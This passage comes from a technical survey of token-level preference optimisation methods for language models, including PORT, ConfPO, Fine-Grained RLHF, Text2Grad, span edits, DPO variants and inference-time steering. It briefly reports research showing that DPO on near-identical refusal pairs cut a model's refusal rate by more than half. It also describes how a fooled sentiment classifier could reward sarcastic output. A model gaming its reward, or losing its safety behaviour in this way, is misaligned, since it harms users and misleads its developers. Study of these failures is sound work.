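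In practice, the developer knows neither the error probability nor the gradient sizes. PORT ranks all the tokens in a training batch by the policy's probability for them. At each position it subtracts the chosen token's rank, $F_t^+$, from the rejected token's rank, $F_t^-$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight is then

$$w_t = \gamma\, e^{-\rho\,(F_t^- - F_t^+)}$$

with $\gamma$ (gamma) at 1.5 and $\rho$ (rho) at 0.3. The same weight applies to both tokens. An overview figure in the paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, but its text and this equation agree that a rejected token which looks too likely should reduce the weight.

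If "fair" ranks at 0.4 and "stupid" at 0.2, the weight is 1.59. If a labelling error swapped the responses, the weight would be 1.41, which is 11 per cent lower and so only a mild correction. In the worked pair, DPO's own shared factor would be 0.574 with the wrong label and 0.426 with the right one, so DPO would weight the mislabelled pair about a third more heavily.

At these settings, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02. PORT therefore gives every token more weight than DPO does, and much of its effect may be the same as multiplying beta by about 1.5. A higher beta would itself limit how far wrong labels can move the policy. The main comparisons don't include DPO with such a beta, so they don't show how much the differences between token weights contribute.

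The noise tests flipped the labels of whole pairs. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, with 30 per cent of labels flipped, LLaMA 2 7B reached a GPT-judged win rate of 67.6 per cent with PORT and 56.8 with DPO. The best rival, SamS, which chooses training pairs batch by batch, reached 64.8. With Qwen3 4B, PORT and SamS were almost level, at 53.6 and 53.8. The next table shows the share of answers that a safety classifier judged safe after training on HH data.

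| Labels flipped | DPO | SamS | β-DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

β-DPO adjusts beta during training. PORT lost only 0.03 as the share of flipped labels doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, while the other methods each lost 0.07. It also led when flips were more common between responses of similar quality, at 0.49 compared with 0.38 for DPO and 0.44 for Dr.DPO, which gives whole pairs different weights.

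These are good results for tolerance to wrong pair labels, but they don't show that PORT finds the faulty tokens within a response. None of the baselines weighted individual tokens. The table also has no row for unaltered labels, so it doesn't show whether the method hurts performance when the data are clean.

PORT needs a reasonably large batch for its ranking. With a small Qwen2.5 model, the win rate was 39.1 per cent with one pair per batch, 42.8 with four and 44.3 with sixteen. Like TBPO, PORT also compares tokens by position, which becomes unreliable once the responses diverge.

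### Gradient attribution and optimal transport

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (ICLR 2026) uses gradients more directly. Its method, TI-DPO, gives more weight to tokens that strongly affect the model's output. It estimates each token's effect with gradient attribution, which measures how much the output would change if the token's input changed slightly. This takes at least one extra backward pass, which ConfPO avoids by using probabilities.

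TI-DPO also adds a triplet loss, which penalises the model unless an item is closer to a good example than to a bad one by some margin. The token weights and the triplet loss serve different purposes, so a developer would need to test the weights without the triplet loss to know whether they help.

OTPO, the method in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, gives more weight to tokens that closely match the other response in meaning. In the worked pair, OTPO would tend to weight the two instances of "question" more heavily than "fair" and "stupid", which is roughly the reverse of SparsePO's ideal mask.

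### Should large gradients count for more or for less?

ConfPO concentrates training on tokens with large gradients, while PORT's theorem gives those tokens less weight. Both can be right, because a large gradient means only that a token will change the model a lot. Whether that change improves the model depends on whether the label is correct.

The theorem also takes the chance of a wrong label into account. If that chance is zero, it gives no reason to reduce any weight. PORT's practical formula departs further from a simple rule against large gradients, since it compares the chosen token's probability with the rejected one's. Across 8,752 tokens, the correlation between this comparison and the quantity in the theorem was only 0.45. The two methods therefore disagree less often than their theories suggest:

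| Chosen token | Rejected token | ConfPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Unlikely | Trains on the rejected token | Raises the weight |
| Unlikely | Unlikely | Trains on both | Leaves the weight near its average |
| Likely | Likely | Trains on neither | Leaves the weight near its average |
| Unlikely | Likely | Trains on the chosen token | Lowers the weight |

The label directly contradicts the model only in the last row. Either the label is wrong or the model has something important to learn, and the probabilities alone can't show which.

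Suppose a model often insults people and gives "stupid" a much higher probability than "fair". If "fair" is correctly labelled as preferred, ConfPO trains on "fair" and may drop "stupid" because it is too predictable. Raising the probability of "fair" still lowers the probability of the alternatives, including "stupid". PORT would give this position less weight than average, which would slow the correction. If the label were wrong and the model well behaved, the same reduction in weight would protect the model from learning the insult.

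ConfPO is therefore the more reasonable choice when the labels are reliable and the model has undesirable tendencies that training needs to correct. Its experiments used labels from AI raters and reward models, which surely contained some errors, and it still improved on SimPO in all four settings. PORT is more reasonable when many labels are wrong and the starting model is already fairly good. It helped in experiments with 20 to 40 per cent of labels flipped. Neither paper tested the other's conditions, so the error rate at which PORT becomes the better choice is unknown.

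A developer can estimate the error rate by having careful raters relabel a few hundred pairs, especially those where the model strongly prefers the rejected response. If the raters mostly agree with the original labels, those pairs are the most useful in the dataset and should keep their full weight. If they mostly agree with the model, PORT's correction makes sense, though removing or relabelling the worst pairs may work just as well.

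## Collecting feedback on phrases and training on it

Token weights from a model only estimate which words people care about. A more direct approach is to ask people, or a strong model, to mark those words. Developers have also derived such marks from written critiques. They have turned the marks into rewards for parts of a response, and used them to guide edits, with the original and edited responses forming a preference pair.

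### Rewards for segments

Segment rewards go back to Fine-Grained RLHF, the method that Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gives one score, at the last token of the response. Fine-Grained RLHF divides the response into segments and gives a score at the end of each, with a separate reward model for each kind of error. The reward for the token at position $t$ is

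$$r_t = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) - \beta\, a_t$$

Here $R_k(x, y, j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for segment $j$, $T_j^k$ is the position of that segment's last token, and $w_k$ is a weight the developer chooses. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The last term uses the token log-ratio $a_t$ to penalise drift. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

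The main test used long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Workers marked errors in the answers of a small model, T5-large, and sorted the errors into irrelevant or repetitive text, unsupported facts, and missing information. When two workers marked the same 300 answers, they rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given clause was irrelevant or a given sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore scored relevance by clause, factual accuracy by sentence, and completeness once for the whole answer.

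Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as ranking answers, but in that time a worker either marked and corrected one answer or compared four. The marks were easier to learn from. The reward model for completeness picked the better of two answers 70.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.2 per cent for a reward model for overall preference.

In a human evaluation on 200 questions, Fine-Grained RLHF gave more complete answers than ordinary RLHF in 19.5 per cent of cases and less complete ones in 9.5 per cent. The rest were ties. For overall quality, it won 30.5 per cent of comparisons and lost 24.5 per cent, or about 61 wins to 49. Chance could easily produce a lead of that size. The method also reduced toxicity in a separate test.

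Separate reward models let the developer adjust the language model's answers by changing the weight on each reward. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made the average answer about a third shorter, but also less complete and less accurate. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the language model copied long stretches of the source passages into its answers.

Sentence scores can also serve as weights in a DPO loss. In *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o scores each sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. The combined score multiplies the log-ratios of the sentence's tokens, and the loss pairs the best sentences of the chosen response with the worst sentences of the rejected one. On Arena-Hard, 2D-DPO scored 30.3 per cent to DPO's 29.4 with Qwen2 7B, and 27.0 to 25.9 with Llama 3 8B. The confidence intervals extend about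 two points either way, so these results don't establish an improvement. Implementers may also need to reverse the scale of the scores for rejected responses, because the printed formula multiplies each rejected sentence by its score, which would otherwise give the worst sentences the least weight.

### From a written critique to token rewards

A written critique can explain what is wrong with a response, but training needs numbers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, convert one into the other in four steps:

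1. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a short critique, and quotes the phrases that the critique praises or faults.
2. A Llama 3.1 8B model learns from these examples to write the same kind of critique and list of phrases.
3. During reinforcement learning, this reward model critiques each new response. Every token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, every token in a poor phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0.
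4. PPO combines these rewards with a KL penalty and updates the policy.

If the critique of "That is a stupid question" quotes "stupid" as insulting, that token gets −1 and the others get 0. TLCR uses similar labels but takes them from GPT-4's edits.

PPO also passes some of each reward back to earlier tokens, because they led to the later ones. In a simplified calculation, the credit shrinks by 5 per cent for every token it travels back. The table compares a penalty on "stupid" with one at the end of the segment, where Fine-Grained RLHF puts it. It leaves out the KL penalty and PPO's value model, which predicts future reward.

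| Token | Penalty at the end of the segment | Penalty on "stupid" |
|---|---|---|
| That | −0.81 | −0.86 |
| is | −0.86 | −0.90 |
| a | −0.90 | −0.95 |
| stupid | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| question | −1.00 | 0 |

With the token-level penalty, "question" gets no blame, but the three harmless words before the insult still do. A well-trained value model would reduce that blame, and the blame on "question" in the other column, because its prediction would fall only once the policy wrote "stupid". Wang and colleagues calculate that a reward 20 tokens before the end counts about 2.8 times as much as it would if PPO received it at the end. Their calculation holds the value model's predictions constant, so the real difference is probably smaller.

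The reward model and GPT-4o often marked different phrases. On general questions from UltraFeedback, GPT-4o had marked only 46 per cent of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor, and the reward model found only 22 per cent of GPT-4o's poor tokens. On code, the figures were 84 and 71 per cent, perhaps because GPT-4o had test results when it labelled the code. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since Wang and colleagues report that the labels agreed with human annotation in 82 to 94 per cent of cases.

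Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback, scored 34.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with Text2Grad, compared with 32.4 with ordinary PPO and 32.6 with DPO. Text2Grad's score fell to 28.6 when GPT-4o labelled phrases without first reasoning and writing an explanation. The policy update does not use the text of the critique, so the critique helps by improving the labels. Text2Grad also did better than PPO on summaries.

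### Turning marked spans into edits

Another option is to use the marks to improve the response, then train on the difference. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Annotators saw two answers to each question, highlighted spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, such as "lacks depth or useful detail", and chose the better answer.

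The dataset covers 277 responses, with 145 liked and 1,303 disliked spans. The same Llama model then rewrote each response from left to right, fixing one disliked span at each step. It could also adjust the surrounding text to keep the response coherent. A response with five disliked spans therefore produced a chain of six versions. An edit-distance check rejected chains in which a step changed too much, and the model tried again.

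The spans were often longer than a phrase. The dataset's statistics list about 115,000 highlighted words, or an average of roughly 80 per span. The experiment is therefore better evidence about local edits than about single words.

Annotation with highlights took 455 seconds per pair of responses, only 9 per cent longer than the 419 seconds for a plain A/B choice. Most of the work in both tasks was reading a hard question and two long answers.

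CH-Wang and colleagues trained one model on each kind of preference pair. Four people then made 263 comparisons between the models' answers to 40 new prompts, and a GPT-4 judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 1383 | 1355 |
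| SFT on the full rewrites | | 1377 | 1353 |
| A/B choices | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, sampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The human ratings imply that the model trained on all the stepwise edits would beat the A/B model about 73 per cent of the time. The size of that lead is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 247 points. The GPT-4 judge gives a narrower interval of 207 to 291 points.

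Stepwise edits lead full rewrites by 22 points, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. This lead is not statistically significant, and the interval includes a lead for full rewrites. Using all 1,303 edits instead of a sample of 277 made little difference. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their protocol yields preference pairs more than nine times as fast as A/B ranking, but they warn against simply counting pairs. For a developer, collecting the highlights and asking for one full rewrite takes less work because it doesn't require the intermediate versions.

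The comparison with A/B training was not entirely fair. All the models trained on edits started from the SFT model, while the A/B model started from the original Llama because A/B data contain no rewrites. SFT alone did not improve the ratings, so it can't explain the gap by itself, but it may have made the later preference training more effective. Training the SFT model on the A/B pairs would have tested this.

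Annotators also differed in what they marked. On 100 items that all of them labelled, agreement on the A/B choice was moderate (Fleiss kappa 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues read this as variety in what people notice. Nobody had to mark every fault, so an annotator who skipped a span might still have accepted someone else's criticism of it. This explanation is plausible, and the success of the rewrites suggests that many of the criticisms were useful. But annotators did not review each other's marks, which would have separated missed faults from real disagreement. Until someone runs that check, one person's highlights are better treated as suggestions for an edit than as correct labels for individual tokens.

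Edits can come from other sources. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) uses people's corrections to machine translations. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents CLAIR, a method in which GPT-4 Turbo makes small improvements to the model's own answer without human marks.

Their experiments also show why the similarity between the two responses in a pair can matter. GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers for one dataset and answered the same prompts from scratch for another. Both datasets used the stronger model's text as the chosen response, but the pairs with revisions contained fewer irrelevant differences. Training on the revisions, with the loss that worked best for them, raised the score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, by an average of 2.9 points over the training run.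 Training on the fresh answers with the same loss lowered the score by 2.7 points.

### Why near-identical pairs can break DPO

Close pairs make it easier to see what caused the preference, but they can also destabilise training. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO on the stepwise edits sometimes led to "catastrophic degeneration". They did not establish the cause, but it may be likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely even as the preference loss falls. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both the chosen and rejected responses losing probability in a small Pythia model trained on HH.

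In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers to see where the lost probability goes. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. They call displacement catastrophic when probability moves to answers with a different or opposite meaning, and benign when it moves to equally good ones.

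A language model represents the text so far as one vector and each token in its vocabulary as another, and a token's raw score is the dot product of the two. When the chosen and rejected responses are one token each, DPO moves the text vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, including those in neither response.

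To illustrate the effect with single numbers instead of vectors, suppose "Never" is −2, "No" is −1 and "Yes" is +2. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so a training step of size 1 changes each token's score by the token's own number.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 80% | −1 | 43% |
| Never (rejected) | 15% | −2 | 3% |
| Yes | 5% | +2 | 54% |

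The step raised "No" from about 5 times as likely as "Never" to about 14 times as likely, so the DPO loss fell. But the most likely answer is now "Yes", because the subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" share, and what remains points towards "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's text vectors over all positions of the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

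$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the product of the two vectors. A higher score means a more similar pair. They computed it for UltraFeedback with one pass through the data and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost, while in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen responses gained.

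Edit distance did not predict displacement in the same experiment, so similar wording alone is not a reliable warning sign. But most UltraFeedback pairs are separate answers to the same prompt, and probably few differ by only one local edit, so displacement could still be why DPO failed on the stepwise edits. A developer can check for displacement directly by plotting the log-probability of the chosen responses during training.

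Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues tried to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using DPO on pairs of its own answers. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

### Remedies for displacement

In that experiment, training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in refusals, and so did keeping up to 15 per cent. Such heavy filtering is hard to apply to a dataset of 277 annotated responses, and discarding close pairs would defeat the purpose of collecting edits. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and changing how the model trains on them.

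A simple change is to add an SFT term that raises the probability of the chosen response. Adding it also prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering raised the refusal rate more. The term's weight is hard to set. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that with beta at 0.1 and a weight of 1, the SFT term pushes the chosen response's probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and its share of the push grows during training.

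DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Write $r^+$ and $r^-$ for beta times the summed log-ratios of the two responses. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big( r^+ - r^- - \lambda \max(0, -r^+) \Big)$$

In an example from the first section, the log-ratios summed to −1.0 for the chosen response and −4.0 for the rejected one. With beta at 0.1, DPO's margin is 0.3 and its loss is 0.554, as if training were going well. DPO-Positive with $\lambda$ (lambda) at 5 subtracts a penalty of 0.5, which gives a logit of −0.2 and a loss of 0.798, worse than the 0.693 at which training began. While the penalty applies, the chosen response's log-ratio has $1 + \lambda$ times the weight of the rejected one's, or six times here. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct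 Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used values of lambda from 5 to 500.

The penalty doesn't remove the incentive to make the rejected response less likely. If the rejected response's log-ratios fell to −20, the logit would rise to 1.4 and the loss would drop to 0.22, even though the chosen response would be no more likely than before. Cho and colleagues therefore propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. Once the rejected response is unlikely, making it even less likely barely reduces the loss.

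Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), also from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, lets the developer decide which way the chosen response should move. They describe two versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r^+) - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

APO-zero raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, which suits data whose chosen responses are better than what the model already writes. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected response more, which suits a model that is already better than its training data. At the start of training, the two terms of APO-down push the chosen response equally hard in opposite directions. As the gap between the responses grows, the upward push weakens. For example, with $r^+$ at 0 and a gap of 2, the downward push is 0.25 and the upward push is 0.105.

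In both versions, the updates fade once the rewards have moved far from zero in either direction. DPO's updates are strongest for pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong. APO's limit may help when near-identical pairs produce erratic updates, although neither team tested this explanation separately.

The two teams got their best results from different versions of APO. With CLAIR's revisions, APO-zero raised the MixEval-Hard score by an average of 2.9 points, while DPO lowered it by 1.7 and APO-down by 5.2. CH-Wang and colleagues tried DPO, DPO-Positive and both versions of APO on each kind of pair. On validation data, APO-down did best for every kind except A/B choices, where DPO did best.

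The source of the edits probably explains the difference. A stronger model wrote CLAIR's revisions, so making them more likely could improve Llama. In the span study, Llama edited its own answers, and SFT had already trained it on the finished rewrites. Most of the chosen responses in the stepwise pairs were intermediate versions that still had faults, so there was less reason to raise their probability.

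## Steering sentiment and style

Token-level training should suit sentiment well, because a few words can decide whether a review is positive. Sentiment is also easy to measure, since a classifier can score thousands of texts without human raters. Researchers have used film reviews to test preference methods since the original DPO paper.

### The film-review test

Christopoulou and colleagues ran the test in five steps:

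1. They took GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, after SFT on IMDb film reviews.
2. The model received the first five to eight tokens of a review and wrote two continuations.
3. A sentiment classifier scored both, and the more positive one became the chosen response.
4. Preference optimisation trained the model on these pairs.
5. The trained model continued openings from a test set, and the same classifier scored the results.

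Zeng and colleagues started from the same SFT model and used the same classifier for scoring.

The average score is the reward. A model that answers every prompt with "wonderful, wonderful, wonderful" might score well, so researchers also measure the KL divergence from the SFT model and plot reward against it. Each saved copy of the model gives one point. The upper edge of a method's points is its reward-KL frontier, which shows the highest reward the method reached at each level of KL divergence.

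Suppose one method reaches a reward of 0.90 at a KL of 5 and another needs a KL of 10 to reach the same reward. The first is better, because it achieved the same sentiment with less change to the model. If the second instead reaches 0.95 at a KL of 10, these two points don't show which method is better, since the first might also have reached 0.95 with more training. The plot compares methods at equal measured drift, which is fairer than comparing them at equal beta, because the same beta allows different amounts of drift under different losses.

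A simple calculation shows how little drift sentiment requires. Suppose half of the SFT model's continuations are positive, and a continuation scores 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The least disruptive way to raise the positive share is to make all positive continuations more likely by the same factor, which costs the following:

| Share of positive reviews | Smallest possible KL |
|---|---|
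| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

As the reward approaches its maximum, each further gain requires more drift, so a frontier normally rises steeply and then flattens. Real training needs more than the minimum drift for a given reward, because updates to shared parameters also change words unrelated to sentiment. A model that has drifted far beyond that minimum has changed in many other ways.

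### What TDPO and SparsePO found

Zeng and colleagues scored each model every 100 training steps until training converged. TDPO adds token-by-token KL terms to the DPO loss. Both of its versions had a better frontier than DPO, and TDPO2's was better than TDPO1's. TDPO2 also kept drift more balanced between chosen and rejected reviews. Raising alpha, the weight on TDPO2's KL term, to between 1 and 5 controlled the drift more tightly but made the reward harder to raise.

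The comparison tested DPO only with beta at 0.1 but TDPO2 with several values of alpha, so DPO's frontier comes from the checkpoints of a single setting. Because a frontier keeps only a method's best points, testing more settings gives a method more chances to improve its frontier.

Christopoulou and colleagues ran a wider sweep, testing every method at 17 values of beta from 0.01 to 20. DPO-Positive stayed closest to the SFT model but had the lowest rewards. SimPO and TDPO1 diverged further from the SFT model and had higher rewards. MaPO, the SparsePO variant that computes token weights from the reference model's activations, had the best frontier at moderate divergence. Its rewards were higher than DPO's and comparable to those of SimPO and TDPO1.

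Models trained with learned masks reached much larger KL divergences than any baseline. Their reward matched MaPO's when reward and KL had separate masks, and was slightly lower when they shared one. Christopoulou and colleagues present this as an advantage because the model can diverge further with little or no loss of reward. On a reward-KL plot, however, the same reward at a higher KL is a worse result. The extra divergence is useful only if it brings another benefit, such as more varied reviews, and the film-review experiment didn't measure variety.

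The two papers also disagree about TDPO2. In the wider sweep, it drifted slightly more than TDPO1 and earned no more reward. One possible reason is that Christopoulou and colleagues set alpha to 0.7, which they describe as the best value for film reviews in the TDPO paper. The published TDPO paper gives 0.5 as the default, and its finding about larger values suggests that 0.7 might lower the reward slightly. The papers also used different ranges of beta, and neither reports how much the frontier varies between repeated runs. Both find that TDPO1 reaches higher rewards than DPO. Running both versions of TDPO with alpha at 0.5 and several random seeds would help a developer choose between them.

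### Which words the masks keep

The share of zero weights in the separate reward mask rose slightly from about 80 per cent, then fell to as little as 20. Raising beta as far as 0.8 affected how quickly the share fell, and beyond that the trend reversed. At high values of beta, both masks were so sparse that the model learned little.

Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that the mask selects the most informative words first and then adds others. Another explanation, less favourable to the method, is that the loss favours tokens that have already moved in the right direction, so the mask could grow simply because training has moved more of them.

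In one example, a reviewer "had to watch it again" and found the acting "pretty good". TDPO2 gave some reward to every token. The shared mask kept a smaller but rather noisy set of tokens. The separate reward mask kept only passages that expressed an opinion, such as "watch it again". None of those three words is positive on its own, so a list of sentiment words would have missed the phrase.

DPO's token values for the same review were less consistent. They were high for "pretty", which only qualifies "good", and for various isolated tokens. This contrast is reasonable evidence for learned masks, but it comes from only a couple of reviews. The colour maps also rescale all values to between 0 and 1, so they show where a method concentrates its reward better than they show how large that reward is.

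### Why a good frontier may not carry over

The same classifier labels the training pairs and scores the results. If it misclassifies sarcasm as praise, training can teach the model to write sarcastic reviews, which the classifier will then score as successes. Scoring the finished models with a second classifier, or having people read a sample, would catch some of these errors.

Sentiment is also an unusually easy case for sparse weights. Christopoulou and colleagues found sparser masks for sentiment than for other tasks and noted "a certain triviality of the task", since the SFT model already seemed able to identify the important words. In code, where a wrong indent can break a program, the reward mask was much less sparse. A method that fails on film reviews probably has a fault in its loss or its code, so they are a good first test, but success on them is weak evidence that the method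 will find the right words in a long answer or a summary.

The test also rewards only the most positive review, so it can't show whether a method could produce a mildly positive one on request. Token weights are used only during training, so adjusting a finished model requires a method that works while the model generates text.

### An added layer with adjustable strength

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, put a setting for alignment strength inside a single model. They copy the model's first layer, insert the copy in front of it, and set the copy's output weights to zero. The new layer initially passes its input through unchanged, so the model behaves as before. They then use ordinary DPO to train only this layer, which holds about 2 per cent of the parameters in Llama 3.1 8B.

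As it writes, the system processes the text twice, once with the added layer and once without, and combines the two sets of predictions by the proxy-tuning rule from the first section. The model without the layer serves as both the base and the reference model, and the user sets the exponent, $\lambda$ (lambda). The added layer has no effect when lambda is 0, its trained effect at 1, and an exaggerated effect above 1. Suppose the original model gives "good" and "dull" a probability of 50 per cent each after "The acting was", and the trained layer changes this to 80 and 20 per cent. The probability of "good" is then 67 per cent when lambda is 0.5 and 94 per cent when it is 2.

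In theory, setting lambda to 2 has the same effect as retraining with half the beta. That equivalence holds for probabilities of whole responses, but applying the rule token by token only approximates it.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B after DPO on UltraFeedback. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. A Qwen model judged Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, so those scores are not comparable with the ones in earlier sections.

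| Lambda | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench, first answer | MT-Bench, follow-up | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 8.48 | 5.94 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.5 |

With lambda at 1, the added layer nearly matched DPO on the full model on Arena-Hard, where full DPO scored 45.5 per cent. On follow-up answers, however, the layer scored 6.70 and full DPO scored 7.80. Higher values of lambda improved first answers but worsened follow-ups and arithmetic. On Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K scores peaked with lambda at 1 and then fell, so the best value depends on the model and the task.

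Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor follow-ups to UltraFeedback, whose conversations have only one turn. Another round of SFT on longer conversations removed most of the decline. Users can also improve follow-ups without more training by changing lambda during a conversation. With lambda at 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second, the follow-up score was 7.71 instead of 5.58.

Unlike token weighting, this method treats every token alike during training and controls the output only through the way the system combines predictions afterwards. A developer could combine the two approaches by training the added layer with a token-weighted loss. The method slows down generation because each new token has to go through nearly the whole network twice.

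The experiments adjusted general helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Zhu and colleagues had no suitable personality data and did not test the strength of a personality trait. Training the layer on the film-review pairs might produce a sentiment control, but their results don't show how smoothly it would work.

### Guidance from a smaller model

In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) use a small trained model, which they call the doctor, to guide a larger frozen model, which they call the patient. Token-level scores are central to training the doctor.

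They get these scores by running the patient on each training response under two prompts, one asking for helpful, accurate and polite answers and the other for unhelpful ones. The importance of a token is the absolute difference between its two log-probabilities. They divide this by the average difference in the response, compress the result to between 0 and 1, and set the token's reward to zero if the compressed value is below a threshold. The remaining tokens get positive rewards in chosen responses and negative rewards in rejected ones.

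The absolute value discards the sign of the difference, which is useful information. If a rejected response contains a polite phrase that the helpful prompt makes much more likely, the phrase gets a high importance score and therefore a strong negative reward. T-REG also uses prompts that contrast a better answer with a worse one, but it keeps the sign and would penalise such a phrase less.

The doctor learns from these rewards through a method based on generative flow networks, which learn to produce outputs in proportion to their reward. Each partial response $s_t$ has a flow $F(s_t)$, which combines the token rewards so far with a learned estimate of the partial response's value. For every stretch of text from position $m$ to position $n$, training tries to satisfy

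$$\log \frac{F(s_n)}{F(s_m)} = \sum_{k=m}^{n-1} \log \pi_{\text{doctor}}(y_{k+1} \mid s_k)$$

A response of 100 tokens contains 5,050 such stretches, and Shen and colleagues describe this as a much richer signal than one label per response. But if the equation holds for every token, it also holds for every longer stretch, because the logs add up. The longer stretches may help training by changing how strongly it corrects each error, but they add no information about what people prefer.

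During generation, the system multiplies the two models' probabilities for each candidate token $z$:

$$\pi(z \mid s_t) \propto \pi_{\text{patient}}(z \mid s_t)^{\alpha}\; \pi_{\text{doctor}}(z \mid s_t)^{\beta}$$

Here alpha and beta are exponents that the operator can change at any time, unrelated to the training coefficients of the same names. If the patient assigns "good" a probability of 60 per cent and "dull" 40, and the doctor assigns them 90 and 10, the combined probability of "good" is 82 per cent with alpha at 1 and beta at 0.5, and 93 per cent with both at 1. With several doctors, each has its own exponent. Shen and colleagues trained one doctor for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and found better trade-offs between the two than other methods did.

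The proxy-tuning rule divides by the reference model's probability, so an added layer that has learned nothing has no effect. The doctor's formula has no such division, so even a doctor that has learned no preferences would make likely words more likely. If both models give two words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and both exponents are 1, the combined probabilities are 69% and 31%. An operator can avoid this effect by choosing exponents that add up to 1.

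In the main test, a LLaMA 7B model answered 300 prompts from the HH dataset, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The guided model won 57.8 per cent of comparisons with a DPO-trained model and lost 35.8 per cent, for a score of 61.0 per cent if ties count as half a win. Without the threshold that removes unimportant tokens, the score was 56.6 per cent. This suggests that sparsity helped, but the difference could be due to chance, because with only 300 prompts each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

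A 7-billion-parameter doctor also guided a 70-billion-parameter patient to a length-controlled win rate of 82.5 per cent over a 7B model. Training the full 70B model with DPO gave effectively the same result, 82.0 per cent, but the doctor's guidance required no training of the larger model.

The token rewards are used only to train a model, as in ordinary token weighting. The doctor model is still used after training, and it must run alongside the patient model for every token and share its vocabulary. None of these experiments tested sentiment or writing style.

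### Choosing a style in the prompt

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested style in *Token-level Preference Self-Alignment Optimization for Multi-style Outline Controllable Generation*. Their method, TKPO, trains a model to outline Chinese magazine and web articles in the style a user requests. One of the two datasets has literary and objective outlines, and the other has concise, moderate and comprehensive ones.

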